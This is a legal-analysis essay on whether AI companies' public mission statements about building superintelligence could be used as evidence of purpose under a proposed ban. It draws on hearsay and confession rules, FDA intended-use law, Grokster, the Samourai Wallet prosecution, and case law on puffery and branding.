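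The rule helps the prosecutor less if she charges an individual. A company's web page is not a statement by one of its engineers, so she could not automatically use it against him as his own. She could still offer it for another purpose, such as showing that he had read it and knew his employer's aim.

A company might want to use the rule against the government, for example to show that officials had urged it to build faster. Kelson notes that, at common law, some courts refused to let criminal defendants use the government's statements this way. They reasoned that the government is a disinterested representative of the public and that no individual can bind the sovereign. The Federal Rules displaced that common law, but a company might still have to argue that the rule applies to the government.

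The company's best protection might be Rule 106. If a prosecutor introduces part of a statement, the defence can require her to introduce any other part that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time. Since December 2023, it can do so even if that part would otherwise be hearsay. For example, Suleyman announced the "MAI Superintelligence Team" in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. If a prosecutor read out only the team's name, Microsoft would insist that the jury also hear "We are not building an ill-defined and ethereal superintelligence", from the same passage. The rule lets a company bring in only what the jury needs to understand the part it has heard, not every reassuring thing the company has published.

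A judge can also exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. A defense lawyer seems unlikely to succeed by arguing that the word "superintelligence" would frighten a jury into convicting, since the trial would be about superintelligence anyway.

### Why "binding admission" is usually the wrong term

Altman's post would be only an evidentiary admission, so he could still testify that by "our aim" he meant a distant hope. A judge who told the jurors that the post settled the question of purpose would be deciding that question for them, which is close to what the Supreme Court objected to in *Sandstrom v. Montana*.

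Even a judicial admission normally binds a party only in the case in which it is made. If OpenAI's lawyers answered a contract suit by admitting that the company intends to build superintelligence, that admission would normally bind OpenAI in that suit. In a later criminal prosecution, the same document would only be evidence, though OpenAI might find it hard to explain away. The closest thing to a binding admission of purpose in a criminal case is a guilty plea to an offence that has that purpose as an element.

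### Confessions in English law

Under English law, a page on a company's website could in principle count as a confession. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Confessions, Unfairly Obtained Evidence and Breaches of PACE* sets out the definition in section 82(1) of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which includes any statement "wholly or partly adverse to the person who made it", whether in words or otherwise, and whether or not it was made to someone in authority.

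The Act's main safeguard would be little use to an AI company. The Health and Safety Executive's *Admissibility of confessions* explains that if the defence disputes a confession, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was not obtained by oppression, or by words or conduct likely to make it unreliable. Companies publish mission statements without such pressure. Section 78 separately allows a judge to exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair, but a statement that a company chose to publish is not an obvious candidate.

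It is harder to say whether a mission statement is "adverse". When most of these companies published theirs, building superintelligence was legal and the statements were meant to impress people. Courts have dealt with a similar problem in police interviews, where a suspect gives an answer he thinks will help him but which later damages his case.

In *Regina v Sat-Bhambra*, a case from the late 1980s about a diabetic suspect's recorded interviews, the Court of Appeal doubted that an apparently neutral or self-serving answer was a confession. The same court later defined confessions more broadly, in a decision summarised in the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's *Practice and Procedure*. The House of Lords reversed that decision in *R v Hasan* (2005). It held that a statement does not become a confession because it damages the speaker at trial, if he meant it to be neutral or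 helpful to himself and it appears so on its face.

By analogy, a company's 2025 statement that it will build superintelligence might not be a confession if a ban arrives in 2027, but it would probably still be admissible. Besides the rules on confessions and agents' admissions, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 preserved an older hearsay exception for statements about the speaker's own mental state, such as an intention. "We will build superintelligence" states an intention, so an English prosecutor could rely on that exception even if a judge ruled that it was not a confession. A statement published after the ban would be plainly adverse, so the prosecutor could use the ordinary confession rules.

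### Laws that read purpose from public claims

Once the jury has heard the statement, the prosecutor has to persuade jurors to infer the company's purpose from it. Courts and regulators already infer purpose this way for some products, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done for decades.

Under US law, a product can become a drug because of what somebody intends it for. In 1963, a federal court in Michigan treated jars of ordinary honey, normally a food, as a drug because the seller claimed that honey was a panacea for various diseases, according to the FDA in the Federal Register (2021).

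The FDA's rule for drugs, 21 CFR 201.128, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. Until 2021, the rule was that their "expressions" determined this intent. The FDA then changed the wording so that intent "may be shown" by their expressions, by the product's design or composition, or by the circumstances of its distribution. The law firm Sidley concluded in *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* that promotional claims were no longer central. The FDA denied changing its approach, citing cases in the Federal Register going back to the 1950s in which courts had looked at any relevant source. Either way, a company's claims are now one kind of evidence among several.

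This makes a disclaimer much less useful. Sellers of synthetic marijuana labelled it as incense or potpourri "not for human consumption", but a federal appeals court treated it as a drug in 2016. Saying nothing does not necessarily help either. When people sold balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert, the court thought the lack of a label might strengthen the evidence of their intent, because buyers and sellers both understood what the balloons were for. In one import case, FDA officials relied partly on the fact that the importer had deleted references to a psychoactive ingredient from its website and blog.

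An AI company could not expect to escape a rule like this just by removing "superintelligence" from its website. But the FDA's rule also has a limit that would help a defendant. The rule does not treat a firm as intending an unapproved use of an approved drug "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that doctors are prescribing it for that use. By analogy, a laboratory's knowledge that its next model might turn out to be superintelligent would not by itself show that the laboratory intended to make it so. The prosecutor would need further evidence of intent, which a mission statement might provide.

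Congress included advertising as evidence of purpose in the federal drug paraphernalia statute, 21 U.S.C. 863, which makes it a crime to sell equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. A glass pipe may be suitable for both tobacco and cannabis, so subsection (e) lists eight kinds of evidence that a court may consider, none of them decisive by itself. They include the instructions that come with the item, the way a shop displays it, its legitimate uses in the community, and "national and local advertising concerning its use".

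*Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994) shows what the advertising is evidence of. Officers searched an Iowa shop and its owner's home in 1990 and seized pipes, scales, substances for diluting drugs, catalogues and advertisements. The owner, Lana Acty, argued that the law was too vague and did not require proof of a guilty mind.

The Supreme Court upheld Acty's conviction under an earlier section with the same wording. The Court read "primarily intended" as referring to an item's likely use, so the prosecution had to prove that Acty knew her customers were likely to use the items with drugs, but not that she personally wanted them to take drugs. It also read "designed for use" objectively, by looking at the features the manufacturer had given the item.

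The decision would support an objective reading of "designed to" in section 7 of ControlAI's draft. But American decisions do not bind English courts, and the draft applies "designed" to an activity, which has no physical features for a judge to examine.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest in subject. Article 3(12) defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements". Suppose a company sells software that sorts documents and advertises it for screening job applicants. The Act treats AI intended for recruitment as high-risk, so the advertisement may bring the software under stricter duties even if its code is the same as an ordinary filing tool's.

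Article 3(12) refers only to the provider's own materials, whereas the FDA's rule also lets the agency look at what customers do with a product. This makes the provider's words more important and gives the provider more opportunity to choose them carefully.

### Grokster and the users of Napster

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court used companies' own words to find a purpose behind software with both lawful and unlawful uses. Grokster and another company, StreamCast, gave away programs that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. Users could share any file, including public-domain works, but a study by the film and music companies that sued found that nearly 90% of the files available were copyrighted. The Court had to decide whether the software companies were liable for their users' copyright infringement.

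Both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service facing copyright lawsuits. In an advertisement it prepared, StreamCast pointed out that the courts might shut Napster down and asked, "What will you do to get around it?" Grokster arranged for searches for "Napster" to lead to its own website, and its name obviously echoed Napster's. StreamCast's chief technology officer said the goal was to get in trouble with the law and get sued, because that was the best way to get in the news.

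The Court held unanimously that someone who distributes a device with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable for the resulting infringement. Clear expression or other affirmative steps can show that object. Besides the companies' approach to Napster's users, the Court noted that neither company had tried to develop filters for copyrighted files, and that both earned more from advertising when people used the software more. It added that, without other evidence of intent, neither the lack of filters nor knowledge that some users were breaking the law would have been enough.

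It was unclear whether StreamCast ever ran the advertisement. The Court thought this did not matter, because the evidence was meant to prove an unlawful aim "by a defendant's own statements". A draft nobody outside the company had seen could do that as well as a published advertisement. This suggests that the memos behind an AI company's mission statement would be as useful to a prosecutor as the statement itself, and perhaps more so, because people tend to be franker in private.

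*Grokster* was a civil case, so a criminal prosecutor using the same kind of evidence would have to meet a higher standard of proof. The Supreme Court also did not finally decide whether the companies were liable. A lower court had ruled for them without a trial, and the Supreme Court sent the case back. Grokster then settled and closed, and a judge ruled against StreamCast in 2006.

### The Samourai Wallet prosecution

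A more recent criminal case followed a similar pattern. In 2015, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill began developing Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin app designed for privacy. Anyone can look up bitcoin transactions on a public ledger, and the app made them harder to trace. Its Whirlpool feature combined equal amounts of bitcoin from five sources in one transaction, so outsiders could not easily match the payments out to the payments in. Another feature, Ricochet, inserted extra transfers between the sender and the recipient.

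Somebody might use these features to hide drug money or just to stop strangers from looking up their savings. Reason's *Keonne Rodriguez on Bitcoin, Privacy, and Going to Prison* (2026) quotes an interview in which Rodriguez compared Whirlpool to smelting gold into new pieces. Federal prosecutors in New York had to prove that the founders had criminals in mind, and they turned to what the two men had written.

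The Justice Department's *Sealed Superseding Indictment* begins its section on the founders' knowledge and intent with their Twitter accounts. In June 2022, Rodriguez used the company's account to welcome "new Russian oligarch Samourai Wallet users". The indictment also quotes a private message in which Hill described a focus on the "black/grey circular economy", and it reproduces marketing slides for potential investors, one of which listed "Illicit Activity" among the markets for a premium privacy service. In June 2025, prosecutors filed a new indictment with no extra counts but more allegations about how the founders had promoted the app, according to MLex's *Samourai Wallet laundered more than previously alleged, new US indictment says* (2025).

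Some of the evidence was more direct. According to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service plead guilty* (2025), Rodriguez told someone in a WhatsApp conversation that mixing was "money laundering for bitcoin". On a darknet forum, Hill recommended Whirlpool to a user who wanted to clean "dirty BTC". After hackers broke into a social media platform in July 2020, Rodriguez publicly encouraged them to send the proceeds through Whirlpool.

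Critics read some of the same posts differently. The Rage thought newly cited posts in which the developers invited Iranians to use Whirlpool suggested that the developers believed they were acting lawfully, as makers of communications software. People who know they are committing a crime do not usually advertise it. An AI company that left its mission statement online after a ban could similarly argue that it honestly thought the ban did not cover its work. This might help rebut an allegation that it knew what it was building, but a mistake about what the law prohibits is not normally a defence.

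Both founders pleaded guilty on 30 July 2025, so no jury had to choose between these readings. They each admitted to one count of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that they knew was transmitting the proceeds of crime. According to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025), the judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four, and fined each of them $250,000. Rodriguez told Reason that he had broken no law. Reason also reported that the Treasury's financial crimes office had advised prosecutors that the company was not a money transmitter, because it never held its users' bitcoin.

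Because the founders pleaded guilty, no trial tested whether their posts showed the app's purpose. The post about oligarchs replied to a politician's message about sanctions and may well have been a joke, as a defence lawyer would surely have argued. The count that the founders admitted also depended on what they *knew* was passing through the app, which is easier to prove than what they designed it for. The case does show that prosecutors are willing to use social media posts and investor slides to allege intent, and AI companies have produced many of both.

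Rodriguez and Hill were also far more specific than any AI company has been. Encouraging particular hackers to send particular stolen money is much closer to a crime than announcing a goal that was lawful at the time. A mission statement is more like the investor slides because it describes the business's purpose in general terms.

### Finished products and unfinished research

The honey, the pipes, the file-sharing programs and the bitcoin wallet all existed before a court had to decide what they were for. In each case the judge could examine the product and how people used it, then rely on the maker's claims to settle any remaining doubt. A ban on building superintelligence would have to work before the system existed, so the court would have to decide what a piece of research was meant to produce.

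In the product cases, the claim also helps cause the use that the law is meant to control. A seller who promises that honey cures diseases gives customers a reason to take it as medicine. An advertisement that offers a way around the closure of Napster attracts people who want to copy music. A mission statement may attract money and staff, but it doesn't change what a given training run will produce. It is only a statement of what the company hopes for, and the company may be wrong about what it can build.

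The product laws also classify things by use, so a pipe for tobacco is legal and an identical pipe for cannabis may not be. The UK draft's test would be what the system could do. Many of the companies' public statements are about use, such as Zuckerberg's examples of recipes and sleep or Suleyman's of medicine. These would do little to show whether Meta or Microsoft was trying to build something that could overpower a government. The prosecutor would need passages that describe how capable the system will be, and these tend to be vague.

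Researchers also cannot choose a result the way a manufacturer chooses the shape of a pipe. Developers often cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do until they have trained it. Training runs with very different aims can therefore look alike, which makes the mission statement more important to the prosecution but also riskier to rely on, because the court has no finished object to check it against.

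The EU AI Act takes promotional statements into account when classifying a system, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development carried out before a system goes on the market or into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The closest existing law on AI therefore does not apply its test of intended purpose to the laboratory work that a superintelligence ban would target.

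Laws against biological weapons are a better match, because they apply to laboratory work. The U.S. law, 18 U.S.C. 175, makes it a crime to develop a biological agent for use as a weapon but allows peaceful purposes such as genuine research. Under that law, a scientist's announcement that he intended to make a weapon would be strong evidence. But anthrax already exists, and an expert witness can identify it in a sample. Nobody has ever examined a superintelligence, so a jury would have to work out what the company was aiming at largely from the company's own description.

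## The view that mission statements are aspirational puffery

xAI's official mission is to understand the true nature of the universe. No customer is waiting for delivery, and no shareholder could say in which quarter the company fell behind schedule. An AI company on trial under a superintelligence ban could argue that all mission statements are like this, and that "we will build superintelligence" is no more a plan than xAI's mission is.

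The argument has considerable merit, because most of the statements describe a future that the company hopes for, without a date or a specification. OpenAI has defined AGI in two different ways, and Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence in his 2025 letter. If a builder announces that he will put up the greatest tower in the world, but has no site, drawings or planned height, it would be odd to say that he has designed a tower. Nobody has yet shown how to build a superintelligence, so the defence could argue that the companies are in the same position, and that the engineers and investors who read their announcements understand this.

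Nobody seems to have made the puffery argument about a superintelligence ban yet, in court or in print. It comes from civil lawsuits, where companies have often used it successfully against shareholders and customers. In its dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI has also denied that its founding promises amounted to a contract, but that argument is about whether the company has to keep those promises.

### What makes a claim puffery

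To identify puffery, American judges usually consider whether a claim is specific enough to be proved true or false, and whether a reasonable person in the audience would rely on it. People tend not to rely on claims that can't be tested. Nobody can measure "the best coffee in town", for example, so reasonable customers ignore it. A laboratory could check "twice the caffeine of our rival's coffee", and a customer who wants more caffeine might well pay extra because of it.

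Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. But Papa John's had also run ads comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's, and the court thought these gave the slogan a factual meaning that could mislead. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the misleading claim affected what customers bought. An AI company's slogan might likewise become more definite if the company published a technical roadmap beside it.

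The best-known English case is *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893). The company advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed, and added that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. When Louisa Carlill fell ill and claimed the money, the company replied that the offer was a mere puff. The Court of Appeal ruled for her, citing the deposit as evidence that the company meant its promise. An AI company that has spent billions of dollars on data centres since announcing its goal might also struggle to dismiss that goal as puffery, although it could reply that it needs the same data centres for ordinary chatbots.

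### Ethics codes and compliance statements

The puffery defense has worked best for companies when the challenged statements expressed their ideals. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), a union pension fund sued HP after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010. An internal investigation into his relationship with a contractor had found inaccurate expense reports. Hurd had publicly endorsed HP's ethics code, and the fund argued that the code had misled shareholders about how he behaved.

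The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for HP. It called ethics codes "inherently aspirational" because they describe how people ought to behave and do not promise that everyone will. The judges also worried that if every breach made the code a false statement, a listed company would be liable for adopting a code that securities rules practically require it to have.

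That reasoning only partly applies to mission statements. An ethics code sets standards for how staff behave at work, while a mission statement describes the purpose of that work. Also, no securities rule required Zuckerberg to write about superintelligence. OpenAI had to describe a mission on its tax returns, but it chose the wording.

The health insurer Cigna won a similar case in New York. Cigna had bought a Medicare insurer, HealthSpring, for $3.8 billion in 2012, and then told investors that it had "policies and procedures" for complying with the rules and expected to spend "significant resources" on doing so. Its ethics pamphlet mentioned acting with integrity. Between April 2014 and December 2015, the regulator sent Cigna more than 75 notices about breaches, and in January 2016 it stopped Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers. Shareholders sued after the share price fell.

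Judge Cabranes (2019), in *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, called the statements in Cigna's ethics pamphlet a "textbook example" of puffery, too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. He contrasted Cigna's annual reports with a prospectus from the solar company Jinkosolar. The prospectus described the company's pollution equipment and said that environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day, and an earlier panel of the same court had let investors sue over those details. Cigna had also accompanied its claims with warnings about how complicated the rules were, which made it sound cautious.

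By this standard, OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is much like Cigna's general statements about integrity. Its promise to assist a rival that has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years is a little more like Jinkosolar's description of its 24-hour monitoring teams, though OpenAI gave those odds only as an example of what would typically trigger the promise.

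After the *Singh* ruling, Judge Colleen McMahon still let investors proceed against the jeweller Signet over what its ethics codes said about protection from harassment, according to Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud*. Pomerantz, a law firm that represents investors, has an interest in playing down *Singh*, but it quotes McMahon as saying that the case had not changed the law on which statements matter to investors.

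### Tesla's self-driving claims

Tesla's promises about self-driving cars are closer to the AI companies' announcements, because they concerned a technology that the company had not finished inventing. Investors sued Tesla and Musk, its chief executive, over statements from 2019 to 2023 about how safe the technology was, what it could do and when full autonomy would arrive. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed the case. According to Electrek, she accepted Tesla's argument that several of the statements were "mere puffing" on which no reasonable investor would rely.

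On appeal, the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) upheld the dismissal without mentioning puffery. The judges held that the investors had not adequately alleged that the statements were false or that Tesla and Musk had made them dishonestly. At least four of the eight predictions about timing were clearly opinions, and the investors had not shown that Musk didn't honestly believe them. Tesla had also warned repeatedly that the technology might take longer than planned, which made it less likely that it intended to deceive. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent. In January, Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported that the panel had refused to rehear the case.

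Car buyers have sued Tesla over a more specific claim. For most of the time between 2016 and 2024, its website said that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin let a group of California buyers sue together over this claim (Tushnet, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025). A few customers had called the claim "mere puffery", but Lin thought their views did not undermine the buyers' evidence, because the test is how a reasonable consumer would understand it. A marketing expert had testified that the promise was clear and central to the product.

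The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 16 October 2026 because there was no proof that every buyer in the group had seen the claim (Chiem, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, 2026). The judges did not rule on whether the claim was misleading, and the lawsuit is still pending (Scarcella, *Une cour d'appel américaine bloque des recours collectifs*). At the end of October, the drivers asked the full Ninth Circuit to review the decision (Chiem, *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*, 2026).

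A newer suit shows why the hardware claim is hard to call puffery. David Waller, who paid $7,000 for the self-driving package with a 2020 Tesla, relies on an April 2026 earnings call. According to *Class Action Lawsuit Alleges Tesla Hardware Promises Were False*, Musk said on the call that Hardware 3, an older on-board computer, "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving. The original claim can be tested against the car, and Musk seems to have conceded that the car falls short of it.

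Realtid's *Domstol* reported, however, that a court in Seoul rejected a refund claim by 88 owners in October 2026 because the package had never promised driving without human involvement. The court said buyers should have known that further features depended on technical progress and official approval. An AI company could similarly defend its own announcements by arguing that everyone knows research may fail.

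### "Don't be evil"

A lawsuit once came close to testing Google's best-known motto in a similar way. In November 2021, three former Google engineers, Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, sued the company in a California state court for breach of contract. WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed ‘Don’t Be Evil’ motto* reported that they had signed conduct rules containing the phrase "Don't be evil". They had circulated a petition against Google working for the US border agency and claimed that Google fired them in 2019 for following its own motto. Google said it had fired them for violating its data security policies.

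Although "evil" is hard to measure, the engineers' lawyer, Laurie Burgess, pointed out that juries interpret all sorts of contract terms. She argued that because Google told employees it could fire them for breaking the rule, "it must have meaning". The court never ruled on this argument. Google settled in March 2022, ending both the contract suit and a related labour board case, as O'Brien reported in *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* (2022). The parties did not disclose the terms, according to Silicon UK.

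Burgess's argument would apply to any AI company that uses its mission statement to run itself. OpenAI told Congress in 2018 that it used its Charter this way. A company that chooses projects or judges its staff by such a text will have trouble persuading a jury that the text is puffery.

### Recent rulings on AI companies' claims

No ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to address whether an AI laboratory's mission statement is puffery. Most of the closest cases concern "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do. In *Dolly v. GitLab*, decided in August 2025, a federal court in California considered statements by a software company that had added AI to its products. Law360 (2026) concluded from the case that phrases such as "we believe" can greatly reduce the legal risk of a claim about AI. National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025) reported in August 2025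 that a federal court in California had dismissed an AI-washing case because the statements were puffery or predictions. This may well have been the same ruling.

Technical language can make a company's statement legally riskier. Law360 describes another 2025 decision in which lawsuit claims based on statements containing technical terms survived an early challenge, while those based on plain-English versions did not. It attributes this to judges being more likely to let a case continue when they feel unqualified to assess a specialised term. It is hard to guess how a judge would classify "superintelligence", which appears in both research papers and advertising.

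Courts have been stricter about claims that a product already exists. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (May 2026) describes a fraud ruling by Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's main business court. Bloomberg Government reads the ruling to mean that a company could be liable if it falsely presents its AI as a working product to attract investment. A mission statement usually describes something the company has yet to make, so the ruling would do little to help an investor who sued over one.

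Cases about harm from chatbots have not settled the matter either. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a parent sued over the suicide of a son who had used the company's chatbot app. A Florida federal judge let several claims proceed, including, according to National Law Review, one under the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

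### Reliance and intent

A man tells his neighbours that he is going to make the most tremendous fireworks in the county. If the display is feeble, they can't sue him, because nobody can measure "tremendous" and no sensible person would have relied on the boast when buying a seat. But if the police later find his shed full of explosives, the boast can be used at trial, despite its vagueness, as some evidence of what he wanted them for.

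The puffery cases all resemble the neighbours' complaint. Cabranes listed a material misrepresentation, a wrongful state of mind and reliance among the separate things an investor has to prove in a securities fraud case. Cigna won because its statements were not materially misleading, and the court said it did not need to consider anyone's state of mind. A ruling that a statement is puffery can therefore leave the speaker's intentions undecided.

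Defendants in criminal as well as civil fraud cases can argue that they were only boasting. Prosecutors charging federal mail or wire fraud do not have to prove that a victim relied on the lie, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Neder v. United States* (1999), but they do have to prove that it was material, meaning roughly that it could have influenced somebody. The proposed ban differs from both kinds of fraud case because, under section 7(1)(a) of ControlAI's UK draft, the prosecutor does not have to prove that the company deceived anyone, and the announcement could be entirely true.

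Likewise, in *Grokster*, the Supreme Court counted StreamCast's advertisement as evidence of purpose even though customers may never have seen it. The Tesla buyers, by contrast, lost their right to sue together because some of them might not have seen the website. Under a ban, the company's guilt would not depend on how many people had read its mission statement.

Some defences against fraud claims might help a prosecutor. Musk's predictions were safer because the investors could not show that he disbelieved them. An AI executive who testified that he honestly expected to build superintelligence would have a good answer to his shareholders, but he would also give the prosecutor evidence of what he was trying to do. Similarly, adding "we believe" turns a claim of fact into an opinion, which is useful in a case like GitLab's, but it also gives a jury evidence of what the company's leaders had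 in mind.

Calling a statement "aspirational" does not settle the question of intent either, because people act on their aspirations. SpaceX says it wants to make humanity multiplanetary. An investor could not sue it merely because there is no city on Mars. But if a court had to decide what SpaceX designed its Starship rocket to do, that ambition would be an obvious place to start.

### The weight of a vague statement

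The defence can let the jury hear the statement and then argue that words this vague prove very little. This is a better approach than asking the judge to exclude the statement as puffery.

The strength of a statement as evidence depends on how much more likely a company is to make it with the prohibited purpose than without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten companies trying to build superintelligence would publish a sentence such as "we build AI to benefit humanity", and that eight in ten companies that only want to sell chatbots would too. A juror who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would then raise his estimate of the chance of the prohibited purpose only from 50% to 9/(9 + 8), or about 53%.

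Now suppose that half of the companies pursuing superintelligence would call it their only product, while one in fifty of the others would. The same juror would reach 50/(50 + 2), or about 96%. Real jurors do not calculate like this, and nobody knows the true proportions, but the example shows why a prosecutor should prefer a statement that companies with innocent aims would rarely make.

Hype makes it harder for the prosecutor to use a mission statement as evidence of purpose. If investors reward any company that mentions superintelligence, companies with modest plans have a reason to mention it, and the word becomes weaker evidence against all of them. A defence lawyer could call a marketing expert to explain this, and the jury might be convinced. The prosecutor could answer that some claims are too costly to make insincerely. For example, a company that promises investors it will sell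 nothing until it has built superintelligence is giving up years of income.

Vague wording also makes it harder to prove the offence from the statement. Even if the jury accepts that a company meant to build "superintelligence", the prosecutor has to show that it meant a system of the kind the statute describes, such as one that could overpower the army or the police. Someone could sincerely want to build an AI that does brilliant medical research, and call it superintelligence, without ever imagining such a system.

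### Two statements, sentence by sentence

Judges in fraud cases usually assess the disputed statements separately or in groups, as both courts did with Tesla's, rather than ruling on a whole document at once. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter is a good candidate for puffery, and SSI's founding statement is about as specific as a mission statement gets, but each contains both vague and specific sentences.

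Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". "Glimpses" is vague, but he was describing something that had supposedly already happened, and Meta's records would show whether it had, so the statement is probably not puffery. It is less useful as evidence of purpose, because he didn't say whether anyone was trying to make the systems improve themselves. It would be better evidence that Meta could foresee where the work might lead.

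His claim that superintelligence was "now in sight" includes no date for its arrival and no definition of it, so a court would very likely treat the claim as opinion or puffery in a fraud case. It is also weak evidence of intent, since a person can expect something without working towards it.

Meta's vision of bringing "personal superintelligence to everyone" would most clearly count as puffery, because no investor could say when the company had broken that promise. The statement is still some evidence of Meta's purpose, since it names something the company wants to exist and to distribute. But a company planning a very good personal assistant could have written the same words.

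SSI's statement opens similarly, claiming that superintelligence "is within reach". This is a forecast, and a court would probably treat it much as it treated Musk's timelines.

SSI's founders describe a laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". This is more than puffery, because an investor could have proved it false when SSI published it if the company had secretly been developing advertising software. It is also strong evidence of purpose because it rules out the usual innocent explanations for training a large model.

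The two tests differ most on SSI's plan to advance capabilities "as fast as possible." No one can measure the fastest possible pace of research, so an investor who complained that SSI had been too slow would almost certainly lose. A prosecutor would disregard the pace. She would point out that the founders announced a plan to make their systems more capable and, in the same document, named superintelligence as the only product, so the document describes both the work and its intended result.

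## The view that superintelligence is a brand name, tested against the law's definitions

An AI company could argue that "superintelligence" is only a brand name, like Apple's "Genius Bar" for the help desk in its shops, which customers don't take as a claim that the staff are geniuses. The company would then deny making any claim, whereas under the puffery argument it would concede that it made one but say it was too vague to rely on. On this view, a prosecutor who cites the name Meta Superintelligence Labs has shown only what Meta calls a department and still has to show what its staff are building.

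### Why a company would want the name

Meta's products fit the view that superintelligence is a brand name well. In his 2025 letter on personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg predicted that glasses would become people's main computing devices, and Meta was already selling smart glasses and giving away a chatbot. That summer it was trying to hire researchers from its rivals, and Altman claimed it had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher with several offers might well prefer a superintelligence laboratory to the AI department of an advertising company. Meta therefore had a good reason to choose the name even if it planned only to build a better assistant.

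The word may attract money too, though SSI's investors were presumably paying for its researchers more than for its name.

Other companies put an adjective before "superintelligence" and use it for narrow tools. Harmonic, a start-up whose software writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, says it is building "mathematical superintelligence". In June 2025, Microsoft published *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, about a system that diagnosed difficult cases from a medical journal. Neither tool could overthrow a government. A defence lawyer could show the jury examples like these and ask why they should take her client's use of the word more literally.

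Some prominent people have described the vocabulary as marketing. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna say this of the term "AI" itself. Amodei told an interviewer in January 2025 that he had always thought of AGI as a marketing term, and Altman came close to saying the same in 2026. These remarks help the defence less than they seem to, because a person can dislike a term and still be working on the thing it names. Amodei still expects companies to build extremely capable AI, whatever they call it.

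One way to test whether a sentence uses "superintelligence" as a brand name is to replace the word with "our AI products" and see whether the sentence still makes sense. "Meta Superintelligence Labs released a model" passes. Altman's post of January 2025 fails, because he wrote that OpenAI was turning its aim beyond AGI, to superintelligence, so the two words must refer to different things. SSI's plan also fails, because its founders promised to build superintelligence without first selling lesser products, and on the branding view those products are what "superintelligence" means.

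The US bill would require companies to submit plans to a new federal department before developing advanced AI, according to Roll Call. Those plans might also give a prosecutor better evidence, because a company would have difficulty arguing in court that a technical plan filed with its regulator was branding.

### Governments use the word as a label too

In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and that American government documents would say "super intelligence" from then on. He also said his administration would "only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concluded that he did not know the word already had a specific meaning in the field.

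Trump made the change official on 29 September with Executive Order 14434. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. For now, SI includes everything that federal law already defines as AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people set, including programs that suggest films.

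On the same day, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about internal controls and outside auditors. The signatures would give a prosecutor little evidence of a prohibited purpose, because the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean little more than AI, and one of the six companies was Nvidia, which mainly sells chips.

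An American company could cite the order to explain statements it makes after the order was issued. Mondaq expects the new term to appear in government solicitations and procurement documents, so a firm bidding for a federal contract may have to describe its chatbot as SI. But the order can't explain statements written before September 2026, including SSI's founding statement and both of Zuckerberg's essays.

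The order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition of SI. If Congress adopted a broad one and later passed the Sanders bill, American law would encourage "super intelligence" and punish "artificial superintelligence". A court could apply both statutes because each would have its own definition, but jurors might need the difference explained.

### The evidence that company leaders mean it

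The branding argument does not explain why some of the people who now run AI laboratories were writing about superintelligence before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg titled his 2008 doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

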